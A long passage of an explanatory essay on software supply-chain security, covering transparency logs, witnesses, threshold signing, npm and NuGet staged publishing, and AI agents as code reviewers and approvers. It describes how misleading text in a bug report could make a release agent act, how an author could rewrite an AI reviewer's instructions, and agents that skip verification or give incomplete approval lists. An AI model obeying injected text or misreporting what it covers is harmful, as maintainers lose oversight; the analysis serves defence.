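These logs arrange their entries in a hash tree. Suppose a log has eight entries, and the sixth records tidetable 2.4.1. Let h₁ to h₈ be the digests of the entries, and let H(x, y) be the digest of x and y joined together. The operator combines the digests in pairs until one is left:

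- a = H(h₁, h₂), b = H(h₃, h₄), c = H(h₅, h₆), d = H(h₇, h₈)
- e = H(a, b), f = H(c, d)
- R₈ = H(e, f)

The operator signs R₈, which is called the root. Changing any entry would change the root.

To prove that the log includes tidetable's entry, the operator sends the ferry company the digests h₅, d and e. The company computes h₆ from the entry for its own copy of the release. It then computes c from h₅ and h₆, f from c and d, and the root from e and f. If the result equals the signed R₈, the entry is in the log. The company also has to check that the entry describes its file. Cosign, Sigstore's verification tool, had a flaw that could make it accept an entry for something else, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) explains.

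With each hash in the proof, the company computes the next level of the tree, which covers twice as many entries. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up only 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A different proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. When the log had six entries, its root was R₆ = H(e, c). To show that the log of eight entries still contains those six unchanged, the operator sends e, c and d. Anyone who kept R₆ can check two equations:

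- R₆ = H(e, c)
- R₈ = H(e, H(c, d))

If the operator had altered the second entry in the meantime, e would be different in the new tree, and no single value of e would satisfy both equations.

### Witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two logs. It could show the ferry company one that contains a false tidetable release and show Marta one that doesn't. Each log would pass both checks, and Marta would never see the false entry.

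Witnesses can stop a log operator from getting two conflicting logs accepted. A witness is an independent organisation that keeps a record of the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after checking a proof that the new log extends the old one. The ferry company accepts a root only if at least k of n named witnesses have signed it. An honest witness will sign only one of two conflicting logs, so the operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to get both accepted. With five witnesses and k = 3, one dishonest witness could be enough. With k = 4, the operator needs three, but no new root can be accepted while two witnesses are offline.

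In October 2025, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log and said witnessing would follow soon. A month later, Sigstore enabled witnessing in the log's software. Witnessing protects users only if independent organisations run witnesses and users' tools require the witnesses' signatures.

Witnesses check that the log is append-only but don't evaluate its entries, so they will sign a root that covers malware.

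### An entry that nobody reads

A log entry for tidetable 2.4.1 proves that someone recorded a signature made with the release workflow's identity, but not that the release was legitimate or that Marta or Joon looked at the entry. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) gives users the job of checking that a release is in the log and producers the job of checking that they meant to sign it. If the producers don't check, a false release in the log will still pass the user's check.

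Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certification authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that millions of devices use to look up websites. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company that runs the service, learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them. Fina said it had issued them by mistake during internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

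Cloudflare operates such logs and runs a monitor that warns its customers about false certificates. But the monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains, because it had too many legitimate certificates to review by hand and hadn't built good enough filters. The outside warnings nearly failed too, because staff misjudged two reports before a third got through.

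Monitors can also fail to receive entries. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, warns that people who fetch certificates from the logs can't be sure they have them all.

A malicious component can stay in a log for years if it uses a name that nobody monitors. Boychenko (2025), in *Go Supply Chain Attack*, describes a malicious imitation of BoltDB, a database component that 8,367 other Go packages depend on. The imitation went undetected for years. Go's tools normally check public components against the checksum database, so the database very probably held the imitation's digest, and the imitation would have passed the check. Monitoring the log for BoltDB's name would not have alerted its maintainers, because the imitation had a slightly different name.

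Sigstore's log, Rekor, can also miss releases, because npm and PyPI accept releases without a Sigstore signature. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks with stolen credentials, involving 41 malicious releases. None had a Sigstore signature in the reconstruction, although Santos-Grueiro had to infer this in some cases. Someone watching only Rekor would have missed them all. Marta and Joon would therefore have to watch the registry as well, and treat any tidetable release without a matching log entry as suspicious.

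The JavaScript package manager pnpm has an optional rule based on a similar idea. It blocks a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. The rule would have flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious releases, because the other packages had no earlier evidence to compare with. It also blocks some legitimate releases, including a security fix for a very popular package that a maintainer published by hand. It can't catch attackers who take over the project's own pipeline, as they did for another 119 malicious versions that Santos-Grueiro counted.

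### Who monitors and who verifies

*Sigstore Transparency Log Monitoring*, a 2025 funding request to the Open Source Security Foundation, argues that "a signature present in an unaudited log adds little value." The applicants knew of nobody who monitored Sigstore's separate certificate log and compared it with Rekor. The existing tool for monitoring Rekor, rekor-monitor, wasn't ready for production use, and they asked for $96,000 to finish it.

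The foundation paid for the work. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that maintainers can now run the monitor as a ready-made GitHub workflow and get an alert whenever their identity appears in a new log entry. This is an improvement, but tidetable should run the monitor from a separate account, because an intruder who can edit tidetable's workflows could otherwise switch it off before publishing a false release.

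Interviews also suggest that few people were monitoring the logs. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 practitioners, eight of whom used Rekor, three of them only in a pilot. The interviewees hardly mentioned monitoring or witnesses. The sample is too small to show how common monitoring is, and some may monitor logs without mentioning it, but the result is consistent with the funding request.

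Verification by recipients seems to be rare too. In *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), every organisation signed its final products, but they rarely used signatures to verify anything. One obstacle is that most packages have no signed provenance to verify. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found it for the latest version of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in each of four large registries, so an installer that required it would reject nearly all of them. Coverage is better among popular packages, where it matters most. Santos-Grueiro found signed provenance for 51.4% of popular npm packages in samples of regularly updated projects.

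Alerts based on the signer's identity can be noisy. When Santos-Grueiro simulated an alert for every change in the full identity on a package's signing certificate, 75.8% of packages with at least two such signatures triggered one. This happened mainly because the certificate names the branch or version tag, and a project that signs from tags has a new tag for every release. Comparing only the repository and workflow reduced the figure to 13.9%, but then a maintainer gets no warning when a release comes from an unexpected branch.

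### Detection and harm

The malicious releases in the 12 incidents Santos-Grueiro examined stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Other public timelines give similar figures of about three hours for Axios and eight for Cline. Outside researchers noticed the TanStack attack after 20 minutes.

Much of the harm from a malicious release happens before anyone can react. PyPI blocked LiteLLM's malicious October release after 104 minutes and an estimated 49,000 downloads. If those downloads were spread evenly, about 12,700 came before the first outside report. Malware can copy a machine's credentials within seconds of running, so withdrawing the release doesn't undo the theft.

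A monitor that checked Rekor hourly would take half an hour on average to detect a new entry, and Marta might be asleep when it did. For a popular package, outside researchers may well be faster. Monitoring is more useful for a small library like tidetable, which few researchers are likely to be watching.

Detection also works better if users wait before installing. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because it comes only from attacks that people discovered, and the BoltDB imitation would have outlasted any reasonable delay. Someone also has to inspect the release during the delay, or waiting only postpones the attack.

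### What agents change

The best measurement of agents here concerns how they install software. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) asked AI assistants to install six research programs from modified copies of their repositories. Some copies contained valid signatures, provenance or other evidence of origin, some contained evidence signed by the wrong party, and some contained none. In just 9 of 1,920 trials, the assistant opened some of this evidence before it installed the program or stopped trying. No assistant ran a verification command in those trials or in 194 more with stronger models.

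Making the assistants ask for approval before each command didn't help, but a script granted every request, so no person had a chance to object. The assistants also had no network access, so they couldn't have consulted an online log. Shan did not test people on the same task, so the study doesn't show that assistants are more careless than the developers they replace, who may not verify much either. Still, Shan sensibly concludes that the program running the assistant should do the verification. If the ferry company's installer rejects any file without a valid proof, it makes no difference whether a person or an agent started the installation.

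Agents could also make monitoring harder by producing more releases. Suppose tidetable has one false release a year. If Marta and Joon publish 12 legitimate releases, one alert in 13 is for the false one. If agents help them publish 1,000, it is one in 1,001, and they will probably stop reading the alerts. This is an inference, but Cloudflare's failure supports it. Cloudflare missed the false certificates partly because there were so many legitimate ones.

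The log entries also don't show which model an agent used or what instruction it followed, which is what Marta would most need to know. A signing certificate from a GitHub workflow names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. If misleading text in a bug report causes tidetable's agent to start a release, the entry will look the same as if Marta had started it. The provenance could include a digest of the agent's activity log, but the redesigned Rekor doesn't store provenance documents. Marta and Joon would have to keep the document and the activity log themselves.

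An agent could be a useful monitor because it could read every entry and compare the code with the previous version. But transparency.dev points out that a package's authors are uniquely qualified to say whether a release is legitimate. A monitoring agent would need to know which releases Marta and Joon had planned, from a list that the pipeline agent can't edit. The monitor should preferably use a different model from the pipeline agent, so that they don't have the same weaknesses.

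Marta and Joon would also need a way to check whether the monitor was working. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) considers certificate monitors that deliberately ignore false certificates. It proposes signed receipts to prove what a monitor has received, and suggests that website owners test their monitors at random. Marta could likewise occasionally sign a harmless test file with tidetable's release identity, without advance notice, and see whether an alert arrives. If the monitor has an independent one-in-ten chance of missing each entry, 20 tests have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of revealing the problem.

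## Release approval by several parties

A monitor can alert Marta to a false release only after someone has signed it, and by then users may already be installing it. Requiring several people to approve each release can stop a false one before it is signed. This depends on the first half of the fifth premise, that the approvers are independent of each other.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed "separation of privilege" among their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They reasoned that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or organisations can each hold a key, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the command. The benefit disappears if one accident or deception can affect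 both holders.

### The Update Framework

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) applied this principle to software updates in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*. They expected attackers to steal some keys sooner or later, and designed The Update Framework (TUF) to limit what a thief could do with them. TUF divides the work of a single signing key among four roles, each with its own keys:

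- The root role signs the list of keys that every role may use. Its holders keep their keys offline and rarely need them.
- The targets role signs the digests of the files that users may install. It can delegate a package to that package's developers.
- The snapshot role, which the 2010 paper calls "release", signs a list of the current versions of the targets records, so that nobody can mix old records with new ones.
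- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the newest.

The timestamp key signs so often that it has to be online, which makes it the easiest to steal. But a thief with only that key can't get users' computers to accept malware, and can at most present an old snapshot as current until it expires. If someone steals a targets key, the root holders sign a new list of keys without it, and users' computers switch to that list at the next update.

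### Three keys out of five

Each role can also have a threshold. Suppose a project gives five people one targets key each and requires three valid signatures on every release. A thief would then need three of the keys to forge a release that every user's computer will accept.

The holders can also lose keys. If two do, the other three can still release. If three do, only two signatures remain, so nobody can release anything, including an urgent security fix, until the root holders replace the lost keys. Losing three of the five root keys is worse, because nobody can then sign a new list. The project would have to deliver a new root some other way, such as by asking users to reinstall the updater.

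In general, with k approvals required from n parties, a forgery takes k stolen keys and a blocked release takes n − k + 1 lost ones. The table assumes a 1% chance that a thief copies any given key and a separate 1% chance that its holder loses it:

| Rule | Stolen keys for a forgery | Lost keys for a block | Chance of forgery | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
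| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.00000005 | 0.001 |

Tidetable has only two maintainers. Requiring both to sign would make a forgery much harder, but a lost key would block releases twice as often as with a single key. Adding a third signer and requiring any two signatures would let releases continue after one key is lost.

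These figures assume that thefts and losses are independent. A threshold would not have helped with eMudhra's eight weak keys, for example, because one script produced them all. A thief who has two of the five keys also doesn't need to steal a third if they can trick another holder into signing.

### Required reviews and protected environments

Most projects rely on approvals that their hosting service records, rather than on threshold signatures. On GitHub, a project can require one or more approving reviews before anyone merges a change, and the author of a pull request can't approve it. GitLab also prevents authors from approving their own changes by default, but a project can turn that rule off.

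Authorship is less obvious when an agent writes the code. If Marta asks Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent, for a change, her approval doesn't count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so someone else, such as Joon, has to approve it. This rule is sensible because Marta could otherwise avoid review by having the agent write her code. But the rule is specific to Copilot. If Marta runs another company's agent under a separate account, GitHub will normally treat that account as the author, and she can approve the change herself.

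GitHub is less strict about AI reviewers. By default, Copilot's reviews are only comments and don't count as approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the requirement, a feature still in public preview. If a project requires one approval, Copilot's is then enough, and no second person has to look at the change. The announcement doesn't mention an exception for changes that Copilot wrote, so a project that uses Copilot to both write and review code should check whether it can approve its own changes.

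According to GitHub, Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review rather than the branch that will receive the change. An author can therefore rewrite those instructions in the same pull request. Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, and they should exclude the instruction files.

Projects can add another approval just before release by putting the release job in a protected environment, where it waits for a reviewer. GitHub lets a project list up to six people or teams as reviewers, but only one of them has to approve. That reviewer can be the person who started the job, unless the project turns on a setting that prevents self-review.

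All these rules count accounts, so they can't detect a case like the October attack on LiteLLM, in which one attacker used two engineers' accounts.

### Staged publishing on npm

GitHub made staged publishing generally available on npm on 22 May 2026, eleven days after the TanStack attack. Joon approved tidetable 2.4.1 through staged publishing. It is meant to provide what npm calls proof of presence, meaning that a human takes part in publishing and authenticates with a second factor. A workflow can't conveniently provide a second factor, so npm requires it only when a maintainer approves the version. A short-lived identity from trusted publishing can queue a version but can't approve it.

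While a version is in the queue, maintainers can download and inspect the archive. They can also see which tag it will get, such as "latest", and nobody can change that tag without rejecting the version and staging it again.

Staged publishing protects a package only if its maintainers close the other ways to publish. npm warns that adding it doesn't by itself make an account more secure, and recommends three further steps:

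1. Delete tokens that can bypass the second factor.
2. Set each package to refuse publication with tokens.
3. Limit each trusted publishing rule to staging, so that npm rejects a direct upload from the workflow.

The third step would probably have stopped the TanStack attack, because the attackers could only have put their versions in the queue. A maintainer who hadn't planned a release would have had good reason to reject them.

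Projects that can't yet use trusted publishing have been able to use stage-only tokens since 18 September. npm refuses direct uploads with these tokens, even if the owner has set them to bypass two-factor authentication, but they can still move tags and deprecate versions. Since the end of September, maintainers have also been able to let a staging-only workflow move tags, which gives it some release authority. GitHub leaves this permission off by default.

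npm plans to end direct publishing with bypass tokens in January 2027. Workflows with trusted publishing will still be able to publish directly, without involving a person, if their maintainers allow it.

Some projects publish hundreds of packages together, and their developers complained about having to approve each one separately. npm is now introducing batches, which let a maintainer approve up to 100 package versions with a single second-factor check. The concession is reasonable because maintainers might otherwise go back to direct publishing. But a person who approves 100 versions at once has probably not inspected them all.

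According to InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available*, the security researcher Adnan Khan urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn on staged publishing that day, while others pointed out that it helps only if maintainers use it. One commenter said it reduces the rate of spread. That seems about right for a worm like Shai-Hulud, because a person would have had to approve each infected release of a package that required staging.

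### Staged publishing on NuGet

NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, introduced its own version of staged publishing on 17 November. Douglas (2026) explains in *Introducing staged publishing on NuGet.org* that a staged package goes through malware scanning and signature checks but stays private until an authorised user promotes it on the website. A maintainer can promote a group of related packages in one action, although they may not all become available at once. Staging is optional, and existing workflows that publish directly still work.

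NuGet's check on the approver may be weaker than npm's. npm requires the second factor at the moment of approval. According to Douglas, NuGet requires the approver to be signed in to an account that has two-factor authentication enabled. If the website doesn't ask for the second factor again at approval, an intruder who takes over a logged-in browser could promote a package.

Permissions on NuGet also depend on who owns the staged upload. A co-owner of a package doesn't automatically get access to versions staged for another owner, so fewer people can approve them.

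### Presence is not a threshold

Staged publishing has an approval threshold of one. Joon can start a tidetable release and approve it himself. His second factor shows only that someone with his login and device was there, not that anyone else agreed.

Adding maintainers increases the risk of a forged release. Any npm maintainer with publishing rights can approve a staged version, so an attacker needs to compromise only one. If each of five maintainers has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If three of the five had to approve, the chance of a forgery would be about 0.001%.

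Marta and Joon could get closer to a threshold by requiring the other maintainer to review every change and by using staged publishing. They still have only two people, and maintainers of small projects often can't find a third to review changes. An AI reviewer is cheap and always available, so it is an obvious candidate for that role.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An agent that reviews another agent's work adds little if both make the same mistakes. Several studies have measured how often different models do.

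Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if picking at random among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This matters for approval because a project will naturally choose the most accurate models as reviewers.

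Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer.

Choosing models that differ more seems to reduce the errors they share. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested all 703 pairs of 38 models. They estimated how similar two models were from how well a compression program could shrink their answers to open-ended questions together, then counted the wrong answers each pair shared on ten other tests. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, which is still more than chance would predict.

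Models' errors seem to overlap more in some specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote discards correct answers that only a minority of models give. A rule that lets any reviewer block a release can use them, but it also leads to more false objections.

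For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Among people, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation r, their average is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Three models with r = 0.77 are worth about 1.2, and three people with r = 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The comparison isn't exact, because the figure for people comes from earlier research and surprising events make everyone wrong together.

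None of these four studies tested code review, but they are still a good reason not to treat a second model as independent without measuring whether it is.

### How much AI reviewers find

The best evidence on bugs comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI reviewers on 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Half of the bugs were found during the original review and half only after the merge. The AI reviewers saw the change and the project's code but were not told that there was a bug.

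The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs with its top five comments. A model from the same family that was about five months older caught 47.7%, so current reviewers may do better still. Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on proprietary code from one large company, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project to find.

Human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs, but only because the researchers chose the bugs that way, so the figure doesn't measure human skill. Combining the human reviews with those of the best AI reviewer raised the share caught to 82.1%. The AI missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught and 35.8% of those that people had missed. People and AI therefore share some blind spots, although the AI caught most of the bugs that people missed.

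*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) is more pessimistic. The best systems it tested caught about a third of known defects, and it recommends that agents assist human reviewers without deciding what gets merged. Its tests included older models, which may explain part of the difference. Gemini Code Assist caught only 8.1% of the known defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A maintainer who judges an AI reviewer by the quality of its comments could easily trust it too much.

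Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

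In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 review each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite the solution but couldn't run it.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The figures are the share of solutions that passed the tests. Claude's review of Codex's work helped a lot, while Codex's review of Claude's work broke 13 correct solutions and fixed only three wrong ones. A reviewer that can only approve or reject can't break a solution in this way, but it could still reject good releases. The difference between the two mixed orders was not statistically significant when they were compared directly, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish which is better.

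### The case for counting an agent

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection. A person has limited attention and usually reads only the lines that changed, while an agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, and apply the same scrutiny at any time.

There is good evidence for part of this. In the study by Yang and colleagues, people's odds of catching the more severe bugs were less than half those of AI reviewers, after adjusting for other differences, but people did better on problems that make code hard to maintain. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also found that AI reviews often focus on different aspects of the code than human reviews do. The best reviewer in Yang's study cost about $3 per change, which Marta and Joon could afford, and took ten minutes. If Joon approves releases from his phone late at night, an agent may well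 catch something he misses.

The case for replacing the person with an agent is weaker. An agent that applies the same scrutiny every time may also repeat the same mistake. The errors in these tests were mostly ordinary bugs, and a reviewer that finds those might miss disguised malicious code like the xz backdoor.

The combined figure of 82.1% also depends on people reviewing just as carefully when an agent is helping. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, because the AI reviews had drawn their attention elsewhere.

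### An agent as the third party

Suppose tidetable requires any two approvals from Marta, Joon and a reviewing agent. A thief then needs to compromise both maintainers, or one maintainer and the agent's judgment. If p is the chance that a thief compromises a given maintainer and q is the chance that the agent approves a malicious release, the chance of a forgery is

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.281, the share of bugs that the best AI reviewer missed, the chance that a malicious release is approved is about 0.0057. This is lower than the chance of about 0.02 under npm's current rule, which lets either maintainer approve alone, but about 19 times the chance with a third person who holds a separate key. The value of q is only illustrative, because nobody knows how often an agent would approve malware designed to get past it.

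If two agents and one maintainer all had to approve, q would fall from 0.281 to 0.281², or 0.079, provided the agents' mistakes were independent. If the agents always made the same mistakes, q would stay at 0.281. The studies of shared errors suggest a value in between, so a second agent would help less than the assumption of independence implies.

Two agents should never be able to release a version without a person's approval. If they could, an attacker would only need to get a malicious change past both agents, without compromising Marta or Joon. SLSA's highest source level prevents this by counting only people toward its two required approvals, but GitHub has an option to count Copilot's approval.

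The agents also must not be under any one maintainer's sole control. If a thief can use Marta's account to rewrite the reviewing agent's instructions, q is close to 1, and the agent's approval adds almost nothing to hers.

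## What an approval covers and what the approver can check

Even if Marta and Joon are independent of each other and nobody else uses their accounts, their approvals protect the ferry company only if they apply to the release that the company installs. This is the second half of the fifth premise. It can fail without any dishonesty, when a computer later runs or publishes something slightly different from what people approved.

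### Description, file, commit and product

Suppose the agent prepares tidetable 2.4.2 and describes it as a fix for a rounding error. If Joon approves that description, his approval covers only what the agent mentioned. The agent may also have updated a component that tidetable uses, and Joon wouldn't know.

The command in an approval request doesn't necessarily show what running it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that approval requests contributed to 31 of them by showing a command but not its effect on the files. A user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever the script contains.

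Marta could instead read and approve the file that defines the release workflow, but that workflow calls a script that determines what goes into the archive. If someone edits the script after she approves the file, the release can change even though the file hasn't.

A commit is a snapshot of every file in the repository, so approving one covers the script too. The approval covers far more than the changed lines that Marta has read. It doesn't cover the compilers and components that the runner downloads, or the project's settings at GitHub and npm.

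Finally, Joon could approve the finished archive, which is exactly what users download. The archive is harder to review than the source, and nothing in it proves which commit it came from. It also doesn't include the other packages that an installer fetches. If tidetable accepts any recent version of a date library, the ferry company may receive a version released after Joon's approval.

Approving both the commit and the archive gives the best protection, provided someone has rebuilt the archive from the commit and got the same digest.

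### The files behind an approved file

In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) used public repositories to measure how often approval of a single file would miss a relevant change. Let A be the set of repository files that a run's configuration leads it to read, starting with the file shown to the approver. Let S be the set of files whose digests the approval record includes. Hossen calls the approval sound if S contains every file in A, because then none of them can change without ending the approval. It is exact if S = A, so that changes to unrelated files don't end it.

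Approving a single file covers everything the run reads only if the run reads no other files. Approving a commit always covers what the run reads, but it also covers unread files unless the run reads the whole repository.

Hossen searched GitHub for workflows and similar files that lead to other files, then checked by hand which files determined the result. This wasn't easy even for a person. Hossen left eight of the 30 candidate lists unchanged, corrected 12 and discarded ten. The 20 remaining cases each came from a different repository and had between two and 44 files, with a median of five.

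Hossen then examined up to 500 past commits in each repository, 5,251 in total. Of these, 542 changed at least one file that the run reads. In 296 of those (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same.

The table applies these counts to a standing approval, one that is meant to last while the project changes:

| What the approval is tied to | Commits that end it | Relevant commits it misses |
|---|---|---|
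| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| Every file the run reads | 542 | 0 |
| The whole commit | 5,251 | 0 |

The first row is common with coding agents. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Copilot CLI and Codex let a user approve something once or give broader permission for a session or longer. Hossen found that standing approvals in Codex and Claude Code match the text of a command and ignore the contents of any file it uses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing approval rule by June 2026.

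The 54.6% figure is imprecise, and Hossen gives a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%. Three repositories account for 203 of the 296 commits, and one of them accounts for 130. Without that repository, the share falls to 43.6%. In the five cases closest to tidetable's, where the files determine what a project packages and publishes, the share was 46 of 81, or 57%.

The sample also can't show how common the problem is across all software, because Hossen looked specifically for files that lead to others. And the study counted every change to a file's bytes, so a corrected typo in a comment counts as much as a new permission. All the commits were ordinary development. They show how often a check on one file would miss a change, but not how often that change was harmful.

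Many workflows can avoid running code that was edited after approval. GitHub records the commit that started each run, and a job that uses exactly that commit can't pick up later edits. The risk remains with jobs that fetch the newest code from a branch after the approval, commands that an agent runs later in a session, and standing approvals.

### Asking an agent which files matter

An agent seems a natural choice to list the files an approval should include, because it has usually read the repository and already writes the request that the user sees. Hossen tested agents in this role in June 2026, using Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent attempted four tasks eight times each, and in each run it had to produce a single digest covering all the files that the approval should include. Hossen excluded two runs in which the agent had read an earlier answer list,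 leaving 62.

The agents computed the digest correctly in 61 runs and covered every file they should have in 59. Only 24 of the records were exact, because the agents often included whole directories. This error is fairly harmless because it leads only to unnecessary requests for approval.

Two of the three failures were serious. In both, the task was to approve a deployment with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud systems from text files. Claude Code listed five workflow files and left out all 42 Terraform files in the workspace, although it wrote in its summaries that the workflow used Terraform. A check based on either record would have accepted any later change to the cloud systems. The digests were correct, so nothing in the records revealed the omission. Across 16 runs of this task, the two agents produced five different lists.

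Asking the agents to say when one file wasn't enough didn't help either. They said it wasn't enough in 44 of the 48 runs where that was true, but also in 15 of the 16 runs where one file was enough.

The test was small, and both models are now well behind the best available. Newer models may omit files less often, but a user still couldn't tell from the record whether a list was complete, so Hossen's remedy doesn't depend on the agent getting better. The program that enforces the approval should compute the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can check. That source could be the deployment tool's own record of what it read, a list that the project keeps and reviews in the repository, or a rule that covers whole directories. The program should treat the agent's list only as a suggestion to compare with that source. It should also run the same copy of the files that it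 checked.

None of these sources is perfect. In two of the three tasks with several files, one important file was outside the directories that held the others, so a simple directory rule would have missed it. For tidetable, approving a commit and building from it would be simpler.

### Approvals that lapse

An approval tied to one version has to end when that version changes. GitHub can enforce this for changes awaiting a merge if the project turns the setting on. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that without this setting, a developer can get a change approved and then add different code to it. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) explains that an approval also becomes stale if the merge base, the commit where the proposal and the main branch diverged, changes, but the approval usually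 stays valid if the new merge base brings in no new changes.

In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter system at MewDesign, the design software company where they work. Five agents plan, write, review and test changes there, and people approve the important steps. Each approval records who gave it and when, the action, target and exact version it covers, its limits, and whether an agent has used it. Before acting, an agent compares this record with the current state of the project. If the approval names commit h and the current commit is h′, the approval is void, even if the proposal still has the same title and purpose. An agent can use each approval only once, and permission to release to the test system doesn't cover a release to customers.

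In the one case the paper follows closely, a new commit arrived after a person had approved the previous one and its tests had passed. The system discarded both the approval and the test results. The reviewing agent stopped when it found that the automated tests for the new commit still referred to an earlier state of the project. This is what the system should do, but it's one episode at one company, and the system's main designer also analysed the records.

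The agents wrote to GitHub through a person's account, so the account name on a record couldn't show whether a person or an agent had written it. Even an approval tied to the right version offers little assurance if the agent can write it.

The same case gives some idea of how much delay approvals can add. Going from a written plan to a tested release took 8 hours and 59 minutes. The plan waited 2 hours and 46 minutes for a valid approval, partly because the system rejected a first reply that contained extra words. Another 70 minutes passed before someone approved the exact commit for testing. The two waits made up 44% of the total time, although the people involved were presumably doing other things for most of the wait.

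The number of requests also grows as agents make more changes. If tidetable had 1,000 commits a year, a standing approval tied to the whole commit would lapse 1,000 times. At the rate in Hossen's sample, an approval tied only to the relevant files would lapse about 100 times. Marta and Joon would still have to read each request carefully enough for their approval to mean something.

### More changes to review

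The volume of work for reviewers has grown quickly this year. According to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), agents started 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. The total number of pull requests must therefore have more than doubled in six months. Over the year to September, users and their agents uploaded changes to GitHub 17.9 billion times, which is more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026).

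These figures measure activity, not how many changes got a careful review. But in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

Waiting times seem to be rising too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. The median time from when a request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. This includes time in the queue, and the study couldn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

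### Frequent approval and careless approval

People approve nearly everything coding agents ask to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Anthropic concedes that most requests are probably harmless, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

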